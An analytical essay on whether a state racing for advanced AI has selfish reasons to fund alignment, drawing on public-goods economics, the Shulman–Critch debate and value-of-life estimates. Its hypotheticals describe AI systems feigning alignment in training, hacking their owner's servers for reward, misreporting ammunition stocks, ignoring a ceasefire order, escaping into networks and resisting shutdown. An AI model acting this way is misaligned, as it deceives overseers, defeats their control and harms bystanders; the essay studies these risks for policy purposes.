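# Whether alignment is a private good for a state racing to build advanced AI

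## Private goods, public goods and alignment in a race between states

Alignment is the problem of building an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reliably tries to do what its principal intends. The principal is the person or body, such as a company or government, whose instructions the system should follow. Economists predict who will pay for something like this, and who will leave it to others, by looking at whether the benefit goes to the payer or to everybody. The prediction matters most when states compete to build advanced AI, because aligning a system carefully takes time and each state fears what its rival will do with that time. Would a purely selfish state that fears losing still pay to align its AI?

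Alignment here means obedience, so an AI that faithfully carries out a cruel order counts as aligned. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this direct alignment and contrast it with social alignment, which also considers the effects on everyone else. They give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network and finds that it polarises them politically. If this dismays Mark, the model has failed at direct alignment. If he doesn't mind, it has failed only at social alignment, because it did what he wanted but harmed society. Selfishness alone gives a state reason to worry about the first kind of failure but not the second.

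A racing state is one that thinks a rival may reach advanced AI first and that coming second would seriously harm it. Alignment cost is the speed, computing power or capability that a developer gives up to make its AI better aligned. A catastrophe is an alignment failure so severe that the state that built the AI, usually along with others, loses control of its own affairs or ceases to exist.

Writers on AI governance often start from the premise that AI safety is a public good and so may be underfunded by default. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposes a joint international safety project among other things, states this in a footnote. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes the problem to the upfront costs of safety research and to its results, which are mostly intangible knowledge that often spills over to people who did not pay for it. If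 this described everything people mean by alignment, a racing state would have little reason to pay for any of it, but it describes only part of it well.

### Rivalry, excludability and externalities

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a grain of rice, which Sally cannot eat once Bob has eaten it, whereas both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Bob can fence off his land, but if he pays for a streetlight he cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by its light. Private goods are both rival and excludable, and public goods are neither. Economists call a good that is excludable but not rival a club good. A film in a cinema is an example, since the cinema can turn people away but one more viewer takes nothing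 from the others.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door even if its owner never buys honey.

Public goods tend to be undersupplied because people can enjoy them without paying. Suppose a radio station costs 150 to set up and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they split the bill, each gains 25. But if Sally pays for it alone, Bob gains 100, and if Bob pays alone, he loses 50. Bob therefore does better to keep his money whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

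### Three goods under one name

The word "alignment" covers at least three things that a state might be buying, and they sit in different places on this map.

One good involved in alignment is the technique, such as a training method or a test that catches a system disobeying. It is non-rival, and once someone publishes it, anyone can use it. The encyclopedia's example is the steam engine, where the idea is a public good and each engine is a private one. If a state classifies the technique, ten laboratories can still use it as easily as one, but outsiders cannot get access, so it is a club good with very few members.

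Another is the aligned system itself, the trained AI that a particular state owns and that does what that state tells it. This is mostly private. Its obedience is rival in a rather strong sense, because a system that carries out one government's orders in a dispute cannot carry out the other government's orders as well. It is excludable as long as the owner can keep thieves away from the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. (All this supposes that the owner can tell an aligned system from one that merely behaves well while people are watching, which is far from certain.)

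If an alignment failure would harm the whole world, preventing it benefits every country, including those that spent nothing on prevention, and no one can exclude them from the benefit.

A state that aligns the AI it means to use produces a private benefit and a public one through the same work. Economists call this joint production, and they call a public good that comes tied to a private one an impure public good. British lighthouses worked this way in the eighteenth century. Any passing ship could steer by the light, but ships also needed space in port, so the ports could charge for the lighthouse when they charged for the berth. People had to arrange that link, whereas in alignment it comes with the technology, because the work that keeps a state's AI from running out of control is largely the same work that makes it useful to the state.

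Tying a private benefit to contributing changes the payoffs. In the radio station example, anyone who contributes might also receive something worth 80 that nobody else gets, such as a right to sell advertising. Bob would then gain 30 by paying alone, instead of losing 50. If Sally also paid, he would gain 105, compared with 100 if he left her to pay alone. He would therefore pay whether or not she did.

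So a private component can raise provision above zero, but it does not raise it to the level that would be best for the world. In a second example, suppose that a catastrophe would cost the state 100 and everyone else another 100, and that alignment work comes in three steps, which cost 1, 4 and 8. Each step lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 5 to the state and 10 to the world as a whole. The state therefore takes the first two steps but not the third, because the third costs more than it is worth to the state, though less than it is worth to the world.

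In symbols, let p(x) be the chance of catastrophe when the state spends x, L the state's own loss and E the loss to everyone else. The selfish state spends until

−p′(x) · L = 1,

that is, until one more unit of spending saves it only one unit of expected loss. The best level for the world satisfies

−p′(x) · (L + E) = 1.

Since E is positive and each further unit of spending buys less safety than the one before, the state stops too early. How much too early depends on how the losses divide between L and E, and on what else the spending gives the state. If the third step also made the AI more useful, and the state valued that at more than 3, it would buy the third step. Where a failure hurts only outsiders, L is zero, so avoiding its own losses gives the state no reason to spend on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same weakness in companies, which have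 less incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties.

Theoretical work on today's AI markets shows a similarly mixed pattern, in which competition does not lead every firm to neglect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a firm that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not collect all the value its safety work creates, while the businesses downstream generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit.

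A race also discourages alignment work in a way the two equations leave out. A state that slows down to do this work may lose the prize, meaning whatever it would gain by arriving first with its AI under control. In a model of racing companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of this contest from that of the externality. It attributes 65 percent of the extra risk to the contest in the baseline and 44 percent when the underlying danger is lower. These figures come from illustrative calibrations and concern companies, but they suggest that the shortfall in alignment work is not only a public-goods problem.

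### How contributions add up

Free-riding damages some public goods more than others. Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, explained in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that much depends on how the efforts of separate countries combine.

Some goods need only a single best effort. An American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines to help American children, and the whole world now uses them. According to Barrett, somebody will probably supply such a good if the benefit to the country that gains most exceeds the full cost. Aggregate-effort goods, such as cutting greenhouse gases, depend on everyone's combined effort. Countries usually make small cuts on their own, because the first cuts cost almost nothing, but they stop well short of what would be best for all.

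Weakest-link goods depend on whoever does least. A disease that survives in one country is not eradicated, however thorough the others have been. Such goods can be hard to provide even when the benefits far exceed the cost. By the figures Barrett uses, smallpox eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control would have and has saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Governments still gave little beyond their compulsory contributions, and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett's later book *Why cooperate?* adds two more classes: mutual restraint, where states must refrain from something, and coordination on common standards.

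An alignment technique looks like a single-best-effort good, since one laboratory's discovery could serve everyone. Avoiding catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good if any one state's failure can harm all. Suppose three states have AI that carries a 10, a 10 and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49 percent. It rises to about 65 percent if the most careless state halves its risk, but only to about 51 percent if one of the careful states does so instead. In a strict weakest-link good, the careful state's extra effort would achieve nothing, so avoiding catastrophe lies somewhere between a weakest-link good and an aggregate-effort good.

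The careful state has cut its own risk by five points but gained less than three points of safety, because in nearly half of all cases somebody else's AI fails anyway. Barrett expects a similar problem with bioterrorism. Because a country gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and cannot count on the others, he thinks countries will spend less on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage. But the same arithmetic gives the careful state a selfish reason to give its technique to the careless one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of AI scientists, accordingly identifies "areas of mutual interest" among companies and nations that otherwise compete.

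### Two attempts to classify AI safety

Michael Wulfsohn applied Barrett's scheme to AI in *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016), an article for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. Wulfsohn assumes that governments lead the development of superintelligence, which makes the article unusually relevant to a race between states. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), by an Oxford-led group with co-authors in China, Europe and the United States, covers much more than obedience, since it counts misuse and other harms as part of safety. It uses three of Barrett's classes, while Wulfsohn uses two.

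| Class | Example outside AI | Wulfsohn | Blomquist and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Asteroid defence | The technical problems of control and of giving an AI the right values | Breakthroughs in formal verification or robustness |
| Weakest link | Disease eradication | None | Basic safety capability and monitoring wherever AI is developed or deployed |
| Aggregate effort | Climate change mitigation | None | Shared standards for assessing safety |
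| Mutual restraint | Non-use of nuclear weapons | Not capturing the benefits of superintelligence for one country or group | None |

Wulfsohn treats the technical problem as a single-best-effort good, which one country often has reason to supply alone. Wulfsohn expects that governments would make a substantial attempt at it if there were no race, but fears that in a race speed may come before safety. Under mutual restraint, Wulfsohn wants states to hold back from turning superintelligence to their own advantage. That advantage is a large part of what makes an aligned system valuable to a state, so a state that fully accepted the restraint would have less private reason to invest in one.

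Blomquist and colleagues come closer to the idea of a private motive when they borrow the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", meaning a group whose members have enough resources, and enough to gain, to supply a public good whatever others do. They suggest that great powers might be such a group for AI safety, setting standards that mainly serve their own interests but still benefit the world. They add that powers acting separately could also speed up the race.

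They acknowledge that the public-good label fits badly in places, mainly because safety work and capability work overlap. In their view, incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms and tests for harmful content can be separated from capability, but technical alignment research and methods for supervising systems on tasks too hard for people to check cannot easily be. A state that shares its alignment methods may therefore make its rival's AI stronger. They expect that countries might keep such tools private to preserve a lead, even where sharing would make everyone safer.

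When alignment work also improves performance, a selfish state has reason both to do the work and to keep it secret. The work is easier to justify in a race because the gain in capability offsets some of the resources spent on alignment. But sharing the technique would help the rival's performance too, so the state has a reason to hide it, which leaves the rival's system less well aligned than it could have been. If a failure of that system would cause harm across borders, the state that kept the secret has given up some of its own safety to protect its lead.

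A few states and companies build the most capable systems and could do the most to make them safe. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that describing safety as a good that the whole world must provide gives those few an excuse to wait for the rest.

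## The argument that a state needs its AI to obey

If a government means to rely on AI to run its economy or fight its wars, it has an obvious reason to make sure the AI follows orders, whatever other countries do. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A state wants advanced AI as a means to its own ends.
2. An AI that does not obey is useless or dangerous as a means.
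3. Much of that harm falls on the state itself.
4. The state can see this.
5. Alignment costs the state less than it is worth to the state.
6. So the state will pay for alignment, even in a race.

Few people dispute premise 1, although it treats the state as one person with one set of aims. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are contested. Premise 3 depends on how the losses divide between the state and everyone else. Premise 4 fails if leaders dismiss small risks, or if they can't tell an obedient AI from one that only looks obedient. The race weakens the argument mainly by undermining premise 5, because it gives the state more to lose by delaying. Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the state will give up something for alignment, which may not be enough.

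Premise 2 needs an argument, though people seldom give one because it looks obvious. An AI might disobey every day or only once in twenty years, and a state that has paid to prevent daily disobedience may have done little to prevent the rare kind.

### The case for the argument

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, makes the argument most bluntly in its article *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024). The article responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects whoever leads in superintelligence to gain a decisive military advantage from billions of automated scientists. The group argues that such scientists are worth having only if they are loyal. A misaligned AI told to hack an enemy's servers may hack its own state's servers if that is the easiest way to seize control of the signal that rewards it. If told to design bioweapons,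 it may release them in its own country.

The group compares this AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. On this view, safety is part of geopolitical power, so a country gains nothing by sacrificing it, and it wouldn't matter if China built misaligned AI first.

The missile comparison makes premise 2 look stronger than it is. When a missile blows up on the launch pad, its owners see the failure and will not rely on the missile until someone fixes it. But the Center for AI Policy also warns that a highly capable AI might repeat its trainers' favourite phrases during training, then pursue its own goals once it is in use. Its owners would think it worked as intended, and it might serve them well for years before they learned otherwise.

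### Shulman and Critch on the great powers

Carl Shulman, who has written about AI risk for many years, made a more careful case in a 2021 online discussion. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had described how competing companies and their AI systems could drive humanity to extinction because nobody reached an agreement to stop. Shulman replied that governments would step in.

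Shulman puts annual output at more than $40 trillion for the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together, and more than $14 trillion for China, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and strong enough to give up a lot for alignment while staying ahead of everyone smaller.

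Shulman also thought they would want to. Their motive would be closer to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other than to the altruism that ideal climate policy requires. Avoiding nuclear war saves a government's own leaders and capital city, while cutting emissions means paying now for benefits that go largely to foreigners and later generations.

Shulman acknowledges that the argument holds only if alignment already works well enough that a government's AI advisers will not blatantly lie to it about a coming disaster. Such advisers would tell leaders that conflict, or havens where nobody regulates AI, could kill them along with everyone else. They would also help the government put down any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow it. This gives a state with fairly well aligned AI a strong reason to deal with the remaining danger, but it gives much less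 reason to expect that a state will work to make its advisers honest to begin with, and a state with dishonest advisers gets no warning. Shulman added that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could stop them.

Critch asked whether this meant that American and Chinese cultures would not race to the bottom in how much control they kept over their technology. Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would run such a race this century, each giving up control and safety bit by bit until humanity died out against its will. Critch gave a single takeover of the world at most about a 3 percent chance. Both estimates had fallen over the previous three years or so, because computer scientists had begun to discuss bad outcomes more freely and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

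The two were closer than this may suggest. Shulman agreed that the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't, which is compatible with a chance somewhat above 10 percent. Neither offered a model or data, so the numbers are evidence of little more than what two well-informed people believed in 2021.

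They disagreed more about how much of the danger obedience would remove. Shulman thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own principal would eliminate most of it, because competition does harm mainly by putting badly aligned systems in positions of power. Critch expected much of it to remain, because many obedient systems with different owners could still together cause a disaster.

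Another participant suggested how that might happen in a war. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them but are worse at bargaining than anyone realises. The systems commit their countries to instant retaliation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that this is wise. Then a crisis triggers the retaliation before people can intervene. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly, and expected an AI that powerful to forecast the risk. The participant answered that leaders might see a system do well in many areas and wrongly assume it was good at bargaining too, especially if a rival was hurrying them.

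Premise 2 is only that a disobedient AI is a bad tool, not that an obedient one is safe, so this story doesn't refute it. But a state that has paid for alignment may still end up at war.

### Alignment that companies fund anyway

Companies, too, need AI that does what they want, and they are already paying for it. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, drew on this to argue that much of the work on aligning one AI with one principal needs little outside help. Preference learning, which trains an AI to work out what people want, has long mattered to advertisers. Robustness research, which aims to keep an AI working when conditions differ from those in training, matters to any company that wants to release a product. On a scale where 10 means most neglected, Critch scored preference learning at 5 for 2015, 1 for 2020 and a predicted 0 for 2030.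 The scores for robustness were 5, 3 and 1. (All of them are, by Critch's own description, entirely subjective.)

Even if self-interest funds alignment, the work may do little to prevent human extinction. Critch rated both fields only 1 out of 10 on that measure, because progress in them would mostly let companies release powerful AI sooner.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, questioned that step in a comment on Critch's essay. He wrote that the step seemed to assume developers release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Better methods would then lead to an earlier release, but the system would be no more reliable when released. He found it more plausible that developers weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed.

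For example, suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at zero and gain 10 points a year. A developer who waits for 50 points of reliability releases the system after five years. If better research raises the gain in reliability to 15 points a year, the same developer releases it after three years and four months, still with 50 points. A developer who waits for a combined score of 100 would also take five years without the research, but with it releases the system after four years, when reliability is 60. So the research leads both developers to release earlier, but only the second releases a more reliable system.

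Critch accepted the description and defended the assumption, arguing that real deployment decisions depend mainly on reliability. If that is right, a racing state has an excellent reason to fund everyday obedience, because it helps the state deploy its AI before its rival does, although the AI will be no more reliable at deployment.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Critch's essay in a draft summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah thought the two of them might agree about how strong the existing incentives were, but was much more optimistic than Critch about governance and did not agree that it was the harder problem. Shah believed firmly in the private motive but had still put the chance of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10 percent if people concerned with the long-term future made no special effort. The figure was that low mainly because of the existing incentives.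 (Critch later gave a similar number for the race to the bottom, which is a different event.)

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an earlier survey of 29 research directions that might help humanity to survive, Critch and Krueger (2020) expect researchers to pursue many of these directions for reasons unrelated to extinction. But they also quote Jason Matheny, who called extinction risks market failures because an individual who invests in reducing them sees "no perceptible benefit". His point applies less to a great power, which is large enough to change the risk noticeably on its own.

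Critch thinks companies have the least reason to pay for protection against the combined effects of many AI systems with many owners. In a 2020 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, Critch named these effects as the most likely source of existential risk. Critch and Krueger add that getting one AI to serve one principal reliably could itself bring a world of many systems and owners closer. Developers would be more willing to deploy such an AI, which could make a race more dangerous, and other people would soon want to copy it or share control of it.

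### Everyday usefulness and rare catastrophe

The phrase "useless or dangerous" in premise 2 covers two very different failures. An AI that ignores one order in ten is useless, and its military users would notice within a week. The dangerous kind is extremely useful until it ignores one order in a million, at the worst possible moment.

In a hypothetical case, an army runs a thousand exercises to test an AI that plans military operations and sends orders to units once officers have approved the plan. The AI obeys every time, including when officers call an operation off, which they always do over the ordinary command network. Training might have produced an AI that does what its commanders want, or one that completes the approved plan unless it receives an order to stop over that network. Both would behave identically in all thousand exercises.

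Then a real war begins. An attack destroys the network, the government agrees to a ceasefire, and officers send the order to halt over an emergency channel that has never been used in an exercise. An AI that did what its commanders wanted would stop, but this one carries on with the plan, and the ceasefire collapses.

A thousand exercises are too few to rule out rare disobedience, even under familiar conditions. An AI with a 0.3 percent chance of disobeying in each exercise would still get through all of them about one time in twenty. Critch calculates that being just 55 percent sure that a million operations will all go safely requires each one to be about 99.99994 percent safe, a failure rate 5,000 times lower than 0.3 percent. The army could hold more exercises, but exercises over the ordinary network would not show what happens on the emergency channel, however many it held.

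Much simpler systems have also done well on tests and then failed outside them. Critch and Krueger describe an image classifier that scored 78 percent on a standard set of pictures but mistook a toy turtle for a rifle from almost every angle. Researchers had designed the turtle to fool it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such failures happen by accident. The failure was also one of perception, not obedience. Still, nobody could have predicted this mistake from the classifier's score.

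Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the gap affects a state's incentives. Suppose the planning AI is worth 10 a year in ordinary service. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a crisis that cuts the network, and in such a crisis the AI disobeys and the state loses 2,000. The expected loss is 20 a year, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so the state would be better off without the AI. But there is about a 90 percent chance that ten years will pass without such a crisis, and throughout that time the AI will seem well worth having.

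Suppose the state can pay for only one of two projects. The first improves the AI's ordinary plans, which is worth 2 a year and will be visible in the next exercise. The second halves the chance that the AI disobeys in a crisis, which is worth 10 a year but won't be visible in any exercise. Premise 2 is true of this AI, because it is certainly dangerous. Yet everyday experience favors the first project. To choose the second, the state's leaders have to take seriously a failure they have never seen, so the argument depends much more on premise 4 than it first appeared to.

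Critch and Krueger make a related distinction between instructing an AI, which means conveying what it should do, and controlling it, which means keeping or regaining command of a situation when the normal instructions no longer work, for instance by shutting the system down. A state gives instructions every day and so learns quickly whether they work, but it may not need control for years. Critch and Krueger note that shutdown is a fine strategy for simple machines but may fail if society depends too heavily on the system or if the system acts to prevent it.

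### How far the methods overlap

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and charitable foundations to distinguish alignment work that makes AI more useful from work that reduces risk. Companies already have strong reasons to make their AI useful, so public money for that kind of alignment may replace money they would have spent anyway. Work on large-scale risks is more likely to be underfunded, because competition pushes developers to spend on whatever gives them an advantage, usefulness is easier to measure than risk, and much of the harm may be an externality.

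The advice assumes a government that acts in the public interest. A government racing for its own advantage is in some ways more like the companies, because it faces the same pressure from rivals and has the same trouble measuring a risk that is seldom observed. But it bears more of the harm than a company would if its own territory and survival are at stake.

Guest and colleagues themselves offer a good reply to all this, which is that the same techniques often make AI both more useful and less risky. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, has produced better summaries and also models that are more likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers proposed debate between AI systems as a safety technique, and found that it could also make image classification more accurate.

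OpenAI's work on GPT-4 shows how far such overlap goes. According to Guest and colleagues, OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, then ran another round to make it less harmful. A tester who used the model between the two rounds found that it tried to fulfil any request, however vicious. When the tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. The same method served both purposes, but OpenAI had to apply it separately for each. OpenAI paid for the second round, which is some evidence that self-interest covers more than helpfulness. That evidence is limited, because the danger was neither rare nor hidden, and a chatbot that recommends murder would quickly embarrass its maker.

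Other techniques are harder to justify by their everyday value. Guest and colleagues mention anomaly detection, or noticing when an AI behaves in a new way. It might have alerted officers that the planning AI was still issuing orders after a ceasefire, but in peacetime it could mostly produce false alarms. Calibrated confidence, one of the research directions in Critch and Krueger's survey, is more likely to justify its everyday use. When a calibrated AI reports that it is 90 percent sure, it is right about 90 percent of the time. Officers could use these figures daily, and the AI could stop or act cautiously whenever its confidence was low. However, if the army had checked the figures only in exercises, they might be as unreliable on the emergency channel as the AI itself.

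Christiano argued further for overlap in the comments on Critch's essay. People can test a system for a property only during training, and Christiano sees making sure it keeps that property afterwards as basically the goal of robustness research. Many people also expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that anyone would have recognised as bad if it had occurred in training. The planning AI fits this description, since any officer who saw it ignore a ceasefire in training would have sent it back. If companies fund robustness research, they are funding work on the problem that makes the planning AI dangerous.

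Companies may not be funding the alignment work that a state most needs. A company loses money whenever its customers or their data change in ordinary ways, so it has good reason to prepare for those changes. It has much less reason to prepare for a war that destroys the command network, so a state would have to pay for that preparation itself, even if it could borrow the methods.

Partial success also carries a danger. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. After a thousand faultless exercises, the army might give the planning AI authority that it would never have given a clumsier system. Guest and colleagues recommend keeping the ability to reverse a deployment if evidence of serious problems emerges, but for the planning AI, that evidence would come only after the ceasefire had been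 broken.

Where the methods overlap, everyday usefulness can make up for some of a government's neglect of rare dangers. Suppose a technique that cost 6 a year improved the planning AI's ordinary work, a benefit worth 2 a year, and also halved the chance of disobedience in a crisis, a benefit worth 10. A government that ignored the crisis would not buy it. A government that gave the crisis half its true weight would value the technique at 7 and buy it, though it would not pay 6 for the protection alone, which it would value at 5.

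## Who bears the losses when a state's AI fails

Premise 3 of the argument was that much of the harm from a disobedient AI falls on the state that built it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of failure. If the planning AI ignores a ceasefire, for example, the army that relied on it suffers, but so do soldiers and civilians on the other side.

In some failures, the state that uses the AI bears nearly all of the loss. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI to track its ammunition, and the AI has learned to report full depots because such reports scored well in training. The ministry finds out that the reports are false when its guns run short of ammunition. A rival state may even gain from the shortage.

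An AI that escaped would do most of its damage abroad. It might copy itself out of a government data centre and break into networks in search of computing power, disabling hospitals and banks in many countries. The state that built it would suffer only part of this damage, although other countries might add to its losses by demanding compensation or retaliating.

If an AI seizes control of the world or kills everyone, its builder loses everything, and so does everybody else.

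### A state's share of the loss and the size of its loss

A selfish state considers only its own losses when deciding whether to take a precaution, so it may spend money to prevent a failure that mostly harms others and ignore one that mostly harms itself. The following example uses invented numbers for a precaution that lowers the chance of a failure by one percentage point.

| Failure | State's own loss | Loss to everyone else | State's share | Value of the precaution to the state | Value to the world |
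|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting inside a ministry | 100 | 5 | 95% | 1 | 1.05 |
| Escape into the world's networks | 100 | 1,900 | 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Takeover or extinction | 10,000 | 230,000 | 4% | 100 | 2,400 |

If the precaution costs 2, the state will buy it only against the takeover, even though it bears just 4 percent of that loss. It won't buy the precaution against misreporting, where it bears 95 percent of the loss, or against an escape. The world as a whole would gain from the precaution against an escape as well as a takeover, so it is worse off when the state considers only its own losses.

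### What one country would pay for a little less risk

American agencies already put a price on small risks to citizens' lives using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from how much people will pay to be slightly safer. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

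About 340 million people live in the United States. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance that they all die would save 340,000 of them on average, which is worth about $4.8 trillion to Americans at the official value per life. The world has roughly 24 times as many people, so a planner who counted every life equally would value the same cut at about $116 trillion. On these figures, an American government that valued only American lives should pay $1 trillion for the cut but not $10 trillion, even though $10 trillion is far less than the cut is worth to the planner.

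The multiple of 24 depends on counting lives equally, and governments don't always do so. Broome's *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives by what people are willing to pay, with no adjustment for differences in wealth. If willingness to pay rose in proportion to income, the world's total loss would be only about four times the American loss, since the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. America's share of the loss would then be six times larger, but its own loss would still be $4.8 trillion, so its selfish reason to act would be the same.

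The country's population matters more. Using the same value per life, a country of five million people would value the reduction at $71 billion and would not fund the $1 trillion programme alone. The states most likely to race for advanced AI have very large populations, so they have more selfish reason than most to pay for preventing extinction.

### Why the figure cannot simply be scaled up

The lives of all Americans, valued at $14.2 million each, would be worth $4.8 quadrillion, which is more than 150 years of the country's output and more than anyone could pay. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, call the value of a statistical life a "local measure" because it describes how people trade a little money for a little safety. They warn that applying it to a whole population can easily give a sum larger than the country's total output over the next 40 years.

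The $4.8 trillion shrinks once people's wealth limits what they can pay. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, considered a person with $60,000 of wealth and a value of a statistical life of $10 million. This person would pay $990 to lower the risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, a little over $9,000 to lower it by 1 in 1,000, and more than $48,000 to lower it by 1 in 100. The implied value of a life falls from $9.9 million to $9.2 million, and then to $4.9 million because the last payment takes most of what the person owns.

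Hammitt found the $48,000 implausible because American households with about that income already spend some $54,000 a year in total. If willingness to pay depended on wealth far more strongly than existing studies suggest, the value would already fall to $5.8 million for a reduction of 1 in 1,000.

A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction lowers each American's risk by 1 in 1,000. Reducing the $4.8 trillion in the same proportion as Hammitt's figures leaves about $4.4 trillion, or $2.8 trillion on the harsher assumption. The estimate therefore holds up fairly well for a small reduction in risk, but it would be a mistake to scale it up in proportion for larger ones, because a cut of a full percentage point is worth only about five times as much as a cut of a tenth of a point by Hammitt's figures. $4.8 trillion is about 15 percent of a year's American output, which a country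 might pay once in an emergency but could hardly pay every year.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the limit into a model from the start. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV,

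where u is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life and β discounts it because it comes later. This person is entirely selfish and gives no weight to future generations. As spending rises, each further dollar means a more painful sacrifice, so the person never promises more than they have.

Jones's baseline assumes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of that half. Under these assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them.

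The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending anything at all is worthwhile, roughly, only if

ξ · T · W > 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would remove, T is the number of years available and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, measured in years of income. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, and the best course would be to spend nothing. So a state can stand to lose everything and still be right, by its own selfish standards, not to pay. Jones also assumes a single decision-maker, so spending lowers the whole risk. A state with rivals can lower only the part that comes from its own AI, unless it helps them to make theirs safer.

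*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a benevolent planner instead of a selfish person. Even if the risk is as low as estimated by Yann LeCun, one of the least worried leading AI researchers, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. That is close to Jones's average for a selfish person. The two models differ too much for an exact comparison, but some resemblance makes sense. Each person has one life to lose, however many others are in danger, so the share of income worth giving up to remove a given risk need not be different for the whole world than for one country, though the same share raises far more money worldwide.

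### The case from domestic benefits alone

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make the fullest argument that a government should spend heavily to prevent catastrophes for its own citizens' sake. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, covers AI disasters together with nuclear wars and engineered pandemics, and counts only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people.

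One calculation uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

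Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, nuclear arms control and alignment research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range for 2021, and apply a steep discount of 7 percent a year because the benefit comes later. This makes the lives saved worth $646 billion. About 80 percent of that, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

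The $646 billion is much lower than the $4.8 trillion above for the same reduction in risk because Shulman and Thornley chose cautious assumptions. They assume that a catastrophe kills only five people in nine, they use about half the current value per life, and their discount halves the total again. With the values they consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount of 3 percent), the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

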